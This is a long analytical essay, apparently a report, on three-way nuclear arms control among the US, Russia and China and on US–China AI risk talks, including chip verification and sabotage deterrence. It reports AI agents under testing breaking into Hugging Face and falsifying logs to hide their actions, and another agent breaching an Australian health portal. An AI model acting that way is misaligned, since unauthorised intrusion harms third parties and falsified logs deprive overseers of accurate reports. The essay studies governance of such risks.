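In May 1972 the SALT talks produced the ABM Treaty and a five-year Interim Agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers. On 17 May, nine days before the signing, Semenov formally stated that the Soviet Union would accept a combined total of up to 50 missile submarines with 800 launchers for the United States and its NATO allies. If the allies went beyond the submarines they already had or were building, Moscow would claim the right to build more of its own.

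Semenov had added the American, British and French fleets together. The United States had 41 submarines with 656 launchers. Britain had four submarines and France had or was building five, each with 16 launchers, for another 144.

Washington did not accept his reasoning. The agreement nevertheless allowed the Soviet Union up to 62 modern missile submarines and the United States 44. American officials justified the difference by citing their lead in bombers and multiple-warhead missiles. Soviet officials could regard it as partial compensation for the British and French submarines. The two governments never settled the question, and they did not have to as long as both could accept the limits.

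On 29 May Nixon and Brezhnev also signed a declaration of principles for their relations. In the text circulated by the United Nations, they said that developing these relations "is not directed against third countries and their interests". China and the NATO allies had little power to hold them to that.

### The 1973 Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War

In 1972 Brezhnev proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union promise never to use nuclear weapons against each other. NATO relied on the American threat to use them if a Soviet army invaded Western Europe, so the promise would have removed much of the allies' protection. It would also have left Moscow free to use nuclear weapons against China. Kissinger spent about a year weakening the text, and a British diplomat, Thomas Brimelow, secretly did much of the redrafting.

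In the version that Nixon and Brezhnev signed in June 1973, each side promised not to threaten or use force against the other, the other's allies or any other country in circumstances that might endanger peace. If a dispute anywhere seemed likely to lead to nuclear war, the two would consult urgently. Under its terms, the agreement did not affect the right of self-defense or their obligations to allies.

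The agreement gave China a Soviet promise not to attack, which Washington could cite in a crisis, but it also gave the superpowers a standing reason to discuss China in its absence. Beijing disliked the agreement, and some European governments feared that the two powers meant to manage the world together.

Despite their promise to consult, the two superpowers soon confronted each other. That October, during the Arab-Israeli war, Brezhnev threatened to send Soviet troops to the Middle East, and the United States put its forces on worldwide alert. The two leaders exchanged messages and the crisis passed, but they might well have done the same without the agreement.

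### China's missiles and the end of the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. Moscow had earlier wanted to count British and French missiles, but Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, dropped the demand. He also gave up a plan to keep 100 warheads on such missiles in Soviet Asia, which Japan and China had opposed. China thus gained from the treaty without accepting any limit itself.

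Over the next thirty years China built a large force of missiles in the banned range, most of them with conventional warheads. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, the American commander in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95 percent of the missiles in China's rocket force would violate the treaty if China were a member. Russia also complained about its neighbors' missiles. In 2007 the United States and Russia jointly invited other countries to join the ban, but none did.

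The United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019. Its legal ground was that a Russian cruise missile violated the treaty, an accusation it had first made publicly in 2014. But when President Trump announced in October 2018 that he intended to leave, he said the United States would build such missiles unless both Russia and China agreed to stop. His national security adviser, John Bolton, had argued as early as 2011 that the treaty constrained the United States while China and Iran were free to build them. Russia's violation probably mattered more to the NATO allies, who supported the withdrawal. China gave Washington less reason to try to save the treaty.

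### The expiry of New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers ready for use. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation over Western support for Ukraine but promised to keep to the limits. The treaty was already weakened when it expired on 5 February 2026.

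Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump first called this a good idea but later said he wanted an entirely new agreement. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, told a conference in Geneva that "a bilateral treaty with only one nuclear power is simply inappropriate in 2026", as IBC World News' *U.S. Calls for New Nuclear Arms Control Treaty* (2026) reports. Beijing expressed regret that the treaty had expired. Lin Jian, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, urged Washington to accept Putin's offer, according to CCTV+'s *China-FM Briefing/Russia/USA/Nuclear Treaty* (2026). China had benefited from limits on the two largest arsenals without accepting any on its own.

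American officials met the Russians in Geneva on 23 February and planned to meet the Chinese the next day. Moscow brought up Britain and France, as Semenov had in 1972. The Kremlin ruled out a new agreement on long-range weapons that ignored the British and French arsenals, according to Fakti.bg's *Reuters* (2026).

On 19 November Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen. They declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", according to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026). They set no date for the dialogue and mentioned no limits on weapons. Putin said afterward that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, told Interfax that there were no grounds to expect formal arms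 control talks soon, either with Washington alone or with both Washington and Beijing.

The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that the five recognized nuclear states have held a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. There was a small change in Shenzhen, where Xi's published remarks left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate, according to the Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). It is too early to know whether he meant anything by the omission.

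### Why Beijing stays out

Chinese officials mostly cite the size of their country's arsenal. In October 2026 Mao Ning, another Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said it would be neither fair nor reasonable to bring China into disarmament talks, because its forces were on an entirely different scale. UA.News' *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair* (2026) reports her remarks alongside a Stockholm research institute's estimates of 620 warheads for China, 5,042 for the United States and 5,420 for Russia. The American and Russian figures include retired warheads.

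The gap between the arsenals makes any three-way limit awkward. If each country froze its arsenal, China would accept permanent inferiority. An equal limit at today's American level would let China build thousands more warheads. The remaining option is for the United States and Russia to cut their arsenals. Trump told Fox News that when he asked the Chinese to stop building, they asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons. Giving up that many would leave the United States with about 1,700 in its active stockpile, still more than twice as many as China has. Trump told Reuters, in *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard* (2026), that it was hard for anyone with 4,000 weapons to give up half.

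Beijing has other reasons. Inspectors could learn where China hides its missiles, which is especially dangerous for a small force. China has also used talks as leverage. It met American officials to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023 but refused to continue, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) suggests starting with advance notice of missile launches. Russia already has such agreements with both China and the United States, and Beijing notified Washington voluntarily before missile tests in 2024 and 2026. The paper also mentions a more ambitious step, a voluntary three-way limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China has about 547 launchers for long-range missiles on land and submarines, so even with its bombers it could probably accept that limit without dismantling anything. The United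 States would then have to decide whether 700 was enough against two rivals allowed 700 each.

### The arithmetic of three

Two rivals can have equal arsenals. Three can as well, but each then faces twice its own number if the other two combine. Suppose that each wants at least as many warheads as the other two together. Call the arsenals A, B and C. The three requirements are:

- A ≥ B + C
- B ≥ A + C
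- C ≥ A + B

Adding the first two conditions, A ≥ B + C and B ≥ A + C, gives A + B ≥ A + B + 2C, which is true only if C is zero or less. Adding the other pairs gives the same result for A and B, so all three conditions can hold only if none of the three powers has any warheads.

If three powers each try to match the other two combined, the buildup never ends. Suppose each starts with 1,000 warheads and they take turns catching up. The first builds up to 2,000, the second to 3,000, and the third to 5,000, and the first then needs 8,000. Each new total is the sum of the previous two, so the totals soon grow by about 62 percent each turn.

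In a 2022 article in *Foreign Affairs*, the American defense analyst Andrew Krepinevich argued that rough parity had helped steady the American-Soviet rivalry, but that no country could have parity with two rivals combined. He compared this to the three-body problem in astronomy, in which the motion of two bodies is easy to predict but that of three usually is not. The American government had similar worries, and in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review it expected the country to face two major nuclear powers for the first time by 2030 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

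### Does anyone need to match two rivals?

Charles Glaser, James Acton and Steve Fetter, specialists on nuclear strategy, replied in the same magazine in 2023 that the United States could deter both China and Russia without more weapons because it needed only a second-strike capability. That capability depends on how many weapons survive an attack, and an enemy with twice as many warheads may not be able to destroy any more of them. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said much the same that year.

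Whether they are right depends on how easily an enemy can destroy the weapons. Suppose a country needs 50 surviving warheads to deter its rivals, and has 400. Each rival can fire 400 warheads, and each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying a missile in its silo. The table compares a force in silos with one on submarines that nobody can find.

| Invented example | Survivors if one rival attacks | Survivors if both attack |
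|---|---|---|
| 400 warheads in separate silos | 80 | 16 |
| 400 warheads on hidden submarines | 400 | 400 |

The country with silos can deter either rival alone, but a combined attack would leave it with too few weapons. It therefore has good reason to watch how many warheads its rivals could fire together, and to build more silos when that total grows. With 800 silos, for example, 160 missiles would survive the combined attack. The country with submarines can ignore the total. It might want a larger reserve, because after retaliating against one rival it would still have to deter the other. That could raise its requirement from 50 to 100, but no further, however many warheads the rivals built.

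Glaser, Acton and Fetter have the better argument on this test because the United States keeps a large share of its deployed warheads on submarines. A combined attack is also less likely than the arithmetic suggests. Russia and China would have to trust each other completely, and whichever fired more of its weapons would be more vulnerable to the other afterward.

But besides preparing to retaliate, American planners aim at enemy missiles, to reduce the damage those missiles could do and to make American promises to allies more believable. For that purpose, the number of enemy missiles does matter. Aiming two warheads at each of China's roughly 350 new silos, which an attacker would have to treat as loaded, would take 700 warheads, or 45 percent of the number New START allowed, and the planners would still need more for Russia.

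Glaser and his colleagues wanted the United States to stop aiming at those forces, since Russia and China could still retaliate with mobile missiles and submarines. A bipartisan commission appointed by Congress took the other view in October 2023 and called existing plans for the American arsenal "necessary, but not sufficient". They disagree mainly about what the weapons are for. A president who wants only to deter an attack can tolerate a growing Chinese force much longer than one who also wants to be able to destroy that force.

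### Why the treaties lasted as long as they did

While China's force was small, the superpowers did not need to settle this argument. If two countries have 1,550 warheads each and a third has 50, either of the larger two needs 1,600 to match the other two countries combined, about 3 percent more than it has. Differences in accuracy or in the number of submarines at sea could easily matter more than those 50 warheads. If the third country has 1,000, each of the larger two needs 2,550, about 65 percent more than it has.

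Washington also had little reason to add Soviet and Chinese weapons together in the 1970s and 1980s, because the two countries were enemies. Moscow did have to plan against several nuclear powers at once, which is probably why it, and not Washington, asked for joint action in 1970 and compensation in 1972. It could still accept the treaties because they left room to arm against China. The 1972 limits did not cover medium-range missiles, and from the late 1970s Moscow placed many of its new SS-20s in Asia. The INF Treaty banned such missiles in 1987, when relations between Moscow and Beijing were improving.

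The United States now measures its arsenal against those of two rivals combined. On 20 November 2026, Trump said of China, "They'll catch us within 10 years" (Tang, 2026, *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*). To match the American stockpile in that time, China would have to add about 300 warheads a year, roughly four times the pace implied by the Pentagon's forecast for 2030.

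The growth of China's arsenal made two-power limits harder to defend in Washington, but it was not the only factor. In 2020, a year before outside researchers found China's new silo fields, Trump's negotiators were already demanding that China join. Biden extended New START for five years in February 2021 without China. By 2026 China had the silos, inspections had stopped, Russia was at war in Ukraine and Trump was president again.

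## Who stands outside the US–China talks on AI?

The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in February 2026. That September, the United States and China, the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and to set up a channel for warning each other of incidents. No other government takes part, and neither do the companies that build the systems.

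### What the two governments have agreed

Xi Jinping held talks with Trump at the White House on 24 September. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi said the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse. American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president.

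The White House published its account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), on the evening of 25 September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments announced the incident channel and a round of AI talks in November. They also planned a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

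Washington calls the talks the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue, because Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. On 28 September a Chinese spokesman, Guo Jiakun, still called them a dialogue on artificial intelligence. He also said the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

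Neither government announced any limit on what it may build. Trump told reporters that the United States was at least a year ahead and would not be "putting on brakes". He also said he was "not looking to open it up" to China, although Xi had just urged the two countries to draw on each other's strengths.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had discussed a notification mechanism with China's vice premier, He Lifeng, before the summit. In a speech on 10 November, he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. He had earlier said that they might also discuss the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors,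 and AI agents that nobody can control. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by itself over many steps, for example by running programs and visiting websites.

In mid-November the channel was not yet working. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that senior officials were mostly contacting each other directly.

### What the Shenzhen meeting added

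Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer coordination against AI safety risks and says that AI must always remain under human control. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. Xinhua mentions neither the incident channel nor a session of the new dialogue.

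The White House had not yet published its own account of the meeting when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed a definition.

Bessent made the most specific claim, telling CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, but elsewhere as speaking only of launching a "major military operation". The narrower version would allow a commander to let a drone choose its own targets in a small clash.

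VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement. When Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included that agreement in their published accounts. Until Beijing publishes the new agreement too, the evidence for it depends on Bessent's word.

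### What counts as an incident?

The two governments have not said which incidents would oblige one to warn the other. Specialists who spoke to the American broadcaster VOA described different cases. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents and unexpected behavior during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI.

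Two recent cases show how much the choice matters. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American company whose site developers use to share AI models. The agents, which OpenAI was testing at the time, falsified logs to hide their actions. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The table applies the three descriptions to these cases.

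| Possible trigger | Hugging Face | Australian portal |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into a site in the United States or China | Yes | No |
| Serious physical or economic harm | Probably not | Probably not |
| Accident or unexpected behavior during research | Yes | Depends on what the agent was being used for |

Under the arrangement Triolo describes, Washington would have to tell Beijing about a break-in at an American company, but neither government would have to report one at a company in Australia.

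It is also unclear who would answer a warning. Triolo thinks the channel would need its own technical staff, perhaps at the two countries' existing AI safety institutes or at new regulators. Senior officials can pass on a message, but they may be unable to judge whether an agent is still spreading or how to block it. Sisson says word should quickly reach both leaders if an incident affects nuclear command systems.

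The two sides would then have to decide how much to tell each other. A useful warning might have to include details of how an agent got past its safeguards. But those details could reveal to a rival what an unreleased model can do, or a weakness that engineers have not yet fixed. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how the two sides protect such information. A government could send only vague warnings, which would be safer for its companies but of little use to the other side.

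Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most that US–China relations allow. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would start by having the two countries discuss how each sees the risks, which would at least help them agree on what counts as an incident.

### The governments that asked for common rules

A few days before Xi and Trump met in Washington, a group of governments made a much broader proposal at the United Nations in New York. Twenty-two political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union were the first to sign their declaration, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Frontier AI models are those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion column in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, lists Germany, Canada, Australia,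 Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among the countries.

The signatories want companies to publish their safety procedures and submit to mandatory testing and outside review. Governments would develop common standards and report serious incidents to one another. The signatories also ask the UN to consider a body that could set standards, check compliance and bring countries together when AI systems pass certain levels of capability. The proposed body resembles the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear material.

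Neither the United States nor China signed. China's absence is harder to explain, since its spokesman called for a central UN role that same month. Britain, Japan, South Korea and India also did not sign. India has long worried that international rules could preserve the gap between countries with advanced AI and those without it.

The Tribune complains in a column that the United States and China are building a private line while other governments ask for common institutions. It warns that the two countries could settle what counts as an incident or a dangerous capability and then present their definitions to everyone else. So far they have settled hardly anything, and the Tribune admits that their competition for foreign markets may keep them from colluding.

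The complaint about information is stronger. If an American or Chinese system broke into a Kenyan ministry's network, nothing announced so far would require either government to tell Kenya. The declaration would have governments report such incidents to each other, but it needs the two countries with the most advanced laboratories to join. Without them, the signatories could often report only the damage, because the company that knew the cause would be in a country that hadn't signed.

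The countries outside the talks are also not a bloc. On 15 November the State Department announced that nine members of Pax Silica, an American-led technology group, had joined it in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains: Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Australia, Singapore and the Emirates had signed both this declaration and the call for control. China has its own international AI organization, WAICO, which India has not joined. When reporters asked about the American declaration, Beijing said it opposed closed and exclusive groups.

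Some of these countries matter to Washington and Beijing even though they have no frontier developer. Japan supplies materials and machines for making chips, and South Korea makes much of the world's advanced memory. Other countries host data centers, so their governments can affect how much computing power Chinese developers get. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centers in third countries.

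### Developers elsewhere and open-weight models

At the end of 2025, the most capable models came from American or Chinese companies. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. The best-known developer outside the two powers is Mistral, a French company that builds its own large models and has published many of them. It has trained them on chips from the American company Nvidia, so it is not fully independent of the US government.

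Many more people can use a nearly state-of-the-art model. Some developers release open-weight models, meaning they publish the trained parameters so that others can run and alter the model. Developers normally train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone with the parameters can often train the refusals away. The developer also cannot recall downloaded copies.

Researchers estimate how far open-weight models lag by measuring how long they take to match the scores of the leading closed models. If a closed model scores 70 on a test in January and no open-weight model matches it until June, the lag is five months. In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated an average lag of about three months. That December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, cited a range of four to eight months.

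Both estimates are about a year old, so the gap may have changed. They may also overstate how good open-weight models are, because developers can prepare a model for well-known tests without making it equally good at other work.

These figures are hard to reconcile with Trump's claim in September that the United States led China by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". The strongest open-weight models of 2025 were mostly Chinese. If they were no more than eight months behind the leading models, China as a whole could not have been a year behind then. The American lead may have grown since, or Trump may have been thinking of chips, where Bessent says China is probably "many years behind". McGuire also believes the United States is ahead, but he thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

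The lag between closed and open-weight models roughly indicates how much time a warning might give the two governments. Suppose American testers find in January that a new closed model can break into hospital networks, and Washington tells Beijing. If open-weight models lag by six months, anyone with enough computing power might be able to run a model with the same ability by July. They would have a dangerous capability without being able to build the next model themselves. Washington and Beijing could discuss the danger in advance, but to do much about it they would need help from other governments and from the companies that publish open-weight models.

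### The laboratories inside the two powers

American and Chinese companies build the frontier models, but the dialogue is between governments. A company will usually be the first to know that one of its agents has escaped its controls, and its government might not find out unless the company has to report it. Triolo points out that both governments would need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could reliably warn each other.

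Unlike Mistral, OpenAI is under American law, so Washington could require it to report. Trump has shown little interest in strict rules. At the APEC summit he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he added that it needed watching. Some people in the industry are more worried. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay that it was hard to imagine humans keeping control of a vastly more capable superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development. Her party had won both houses of Congress on 3 November, so a reporting law may have a better chance there than before, but Trump could veto it.

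Chinese systems worry American officials too. Bessent has said that people are using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, and he considers the American lead the best defense. If he meant open-weight models, the attackers could be anywhere, and the Chinese developer might not know about the attacks.

Other countries can suffer the effects of these AI systems without having comparable ones. Australia has no frontier developer, yet an American company's agent got into its health data portal. Australia signed the call for control and belongs to Pax Silica, but it has no place in the US–China channel. It has a mutual defense treaty with the United States, so it can at least press Washington to explain what happened. Kenya and Kazakhstan also signed the call but have no such treaty, so they might find it harder to get an answer.

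## How far does the Chinese case carry over to AI?

Proposals for governing AI borrow heavily from nuclear history, and many scholars doubt that they should. Hatz collects their objections in a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age. AI has uses across the whole economy, while a bomb is only a weapon. AI is digital and hard to detect, private companies build it, experts disagree about its dangers, and nobody knows how fast it will advance. She answers that the differences can be instructive. If a nuclear policy worked for reasons that do not apply to AI, governments should know that before they copy it. This is a good reason to study China's bomb, but it does little to justify imitating the treaties that followed.

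### What an outsider can see

American analysts had photographs of both Lop Nur and Lanzhou, and at first misread both sites. Large data centers raise a similar difficulty. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that by 2030 a single training run, the computation that produces a new model, could need 5 gigawatts, as much power as a city of a million people. A satellite can find a site that size, but its photographs do not show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

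Training or stealing an AI model also leaves less evidence afterward than a nuclear test does. Within days of China's test, American aircraft had collected debris that showed what the bomb was made of. A developer can finish a training run without telling anyone, and a thief who copies a model's parameters leaves the original in place.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes AI chips with a built-in processor that could prove to foreign governments how the chips had been used. Inspectors would closely test one in every thousand chips. If someone slipped 1,000 tampered chips into production, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. For 100 tampered chips, it would be under 10 percent. Sampling could therefore expose a large secret project that used many tampered chips, but it would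 probably miss a single one, which might be enough to steal a finished model.

Detection also becomes harder as training methods improve. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues report that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by two-thirds each year. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 1,000 chips today. At that rate it would take 111 in two years and 12 in four. Their draft treaty would let people keep up to 16 top chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. Training could therefore come to fit within that limit, which is why they also want to restrict research into better methods. Enriching uranium also became cheaper over the decades, but much more slowly.

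### How much time a strike or an embargo buys

Robert Johnson thought in 1964 that bombing China's plants would delay its program by four or five years at best. Bombing a data center might cause a much shorter delay. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the fastest-built frontier data center so far took around four months, and the fastest planned gigawatt one would take twelve. The owner would also have to replace the chips, which could take longer. But an owner that had stored copies of its models elsewhere could resume where it had stopped. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) concludes that threats of sabotage could hold back the most advanced systems for a while but probably could not stop progress permanently.

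The value of a delay also depends on how far behind the next developer is. Suppose the leading developer is seven months ahead of a third one, and an attack sets the leader back by twelve months. The third developer then leads by five months. An attack on China in 1964 would have carried no such risk, because no other enemy of the United States was a few months behind China.

The same problem limits voluntary pauses. Scher and his coauthors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These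 are rough guesses, but they show how much a two-power agreement depends on other countries.

Refusing to sell chips may work better than bombing. When Moscow withdrew its specialists in 1960, it had already supplied much of what China needed. Chip sellers keep their leverage longer if, as Belfield expects, advanced chips become outdated within a few years or even months, because a buyer cannot stockpile them for long. Many steps in making these chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Control over the chip supply is the clearest advantage that governments now have over the officials of 1964. However, a developer with better methods needs fewer chips, and an embargo gives developers a strong reason to look for such methods.

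### Sabotage as a deterrent among several countries

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals will sabotage any country's bid for dominance through AI, and that this threat can deter such bids. It calls the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Saboteurs could begin with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centers. As a precedent, the paper cites the fact that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear program. For everyone else, it recommends nonproliferation, with governments tracking advanced chips as they track enriched uranium and keeping dangerous AI in the hands of "rational actors".

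If any capable rival can disable a project, a third country can too. That strengthens the deterrent, since a developer must fear several saboteurs, but it also creates more opportunities for mistakes. Suppose each rival independently has a 10 percent chance in a given year of wrongly concluding that a project has become dangerous and attacking it. With four rivals, the chance of at least one mistaken attack is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. The victim might also blame the wrong country, as American navy officials feared in 1965, and a cyberattack is easier to disguise than a missile.

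*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that countries would have to detect and stop a dangerous project faster than any country could complete one in secret. If detection and response take three months, a third country that needs only two months could finish before it is stopped, even if the United States and China would each need a year.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, one of the main critiques, argues that the limits on AI development would be unclear and hard to monitor, and questions whether sabotage could stop progress. But it treats the United States and China as the two parties and does not consider sabotage by a third country. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* adds that AI progress has no line as unmistakable as a nuclear attack. Both problems get worse with more countries, because each may set the limit in a different place.

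Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that superintelligence would cause severe tension between countries whether or not anyone adopted their framework. They are right that governments could be tempted to sabotage each other without it, but the United States was tempted to attack China's nuclear program in 1964 and did not.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that researchers disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack over AI is. They suggest that the United States could lower the risk by making believable commitments not to threaten other countries' survival. A rival that expects to catch up needs to trust such a commitment only until it has caught up. The same reasoning suggests that a small country with no prospect of catching up would have to trust it indefinitely, which is much harder.

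### Would the two powers enforce limits together?

Scher and his colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress toward superintelligence. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The two powers would be the first members of its governing council. Scher and his colleagues expect almost every other country to join, drawn by access to AI infrastructure and by the two powers' influence. Countries that refused would face export controls and sanctions, and the coalition could then disrupt their projects in unspecified ways.

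The best objection to this plan is that Moscow would not discuss joint action against China's program in 1963 and 1964, and some American officials thought a Chinese bomb could help deter Moscow.

Scher and colleagues make the strong counterargument that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. Khrushchev could say that China's bombs would be aimed at the imperialists. If developers cannot control a superintelligence, neither power can take similar comfort in where it was built, and neither could use it as a counterweight.

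But the reply works only if both governments fear losing control of AI more than they fear each other. If Washington mainly worries about Chinese military power, it might welcome a leading developer in Japan or Britain. Beijing might likewise tolerate one in a country that resists American pressure. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to stop. Since then the two have agreed to talk, but Trump still describes AI mainly as a race the United States is winning. For now, the temptation to favor a friendly third developer is probably at least as strong as it was in 1964.

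### Who gets to write the rules?

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. According to one explanation that Hatz reports, the plan failed because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to make American dominance permanent. China made a similar charge against the test ban in 1963.

The MIRI draft is fairer than the test ban in one respect, because it would also stop the two countries that lead it. But its limit of 10²⁴ operations for training a model is lower than what their companies have already used. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about four times the limit to train, and OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twenty times. A newcomer could download DeepSeek-R1 but would be forbidden to train a comparable model, while American companies could go on using larger models whose weights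 they had kept private. India could object, as Beijing did in 1963, that the leading countries had banned only what they no longer needed to do.

Belfield proposes a wider agreement modeled on the NPT. Countries would have to accept safety rules and international monitoring to buy large quantities of advanced chips. Only a few producers would need to take part, in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Unlike the NPT, the agreement would have no cutoff date, so any country could qualify by accepting the rules. This would partly answer India's complaint about permanent inequality.

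Belfield's plan would still divide countries into those that grant access and those that apply for it. He admits that this could seem unfair, and that chip importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent it. He also expects the monitoring agency to begin with American allies and without China, one of the two leading AI powers. He replies that China already faces American chip controls, and that the agreement would at least offer it a way out of them. Beijing could answer that this would require letting American allies judge its conduct.

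The plan has some appeal for countries without frontier developers. Their companies could use advanced chips, and the countries would have some assurance that no neighbor was hosting uninspected projects, much as the NPT reassures non-nuclear countries about each other.

Technology could make inspections easier to trust, but only up to a point. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each build one of two security processors for every AI chip, and that the chip would shut down if the processors disagreed. Outsiders could rely on this arrangement as long as they believed the blocs were not colluding. Governments that already suspect a US–China duopoly would find that hard to believe.

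### Could a late developer settle for an older system?

China's small arsenal gave it security because a few surviving warheads could destroy cities, no matter how many warheads the enemy had. Some uses of AI depend much more on how one system compares with another. If a country relies on an older model to find flaws in its hospital networks, an attacker with a newer model may find flaws that the older one missed. The older model is still useful for medicine, business and much military work, but it may offer little protection against a better one.

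China also had less reason to keep building than AI companies do, because extra warheads brought in no money, while companies compete to sell better models. If the cost of matching an old model really falls by two-thirds each year, a country that developed AI late could hold its position cheaply. But its government would have to accept staying behind, even though its companies might want to catch up.

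The closest equivalent to China's small arsenal may be the ability to sabotage someone else's AI. Hendrycks and his coauthors consider it implausible that developers could secure their projects against a superpower. If a middling country could also do serious damage to a leading data center, it might deter threats without building a frontier model of its own. But it would need to be confident that its access would still work in a crisis, and developers constantly repair the weaknesses it would rely on.

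A country could also rely on the nuclear weapons it already has. Patell and Guest stress that nobody knows whether AI could ever allow one country to overwhelm the rest, partly because that country would have to reduce the harm from nuclear retaliation to a tolerable level. France or India might therefore feel safe with mediocre AI for some time. But as AI improves, any country with few warheads could come to fear that a first strike and missile defenses could defeat its small force, the same fear that probably led China to enlarge its arsenal.

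### If a third developer catches up

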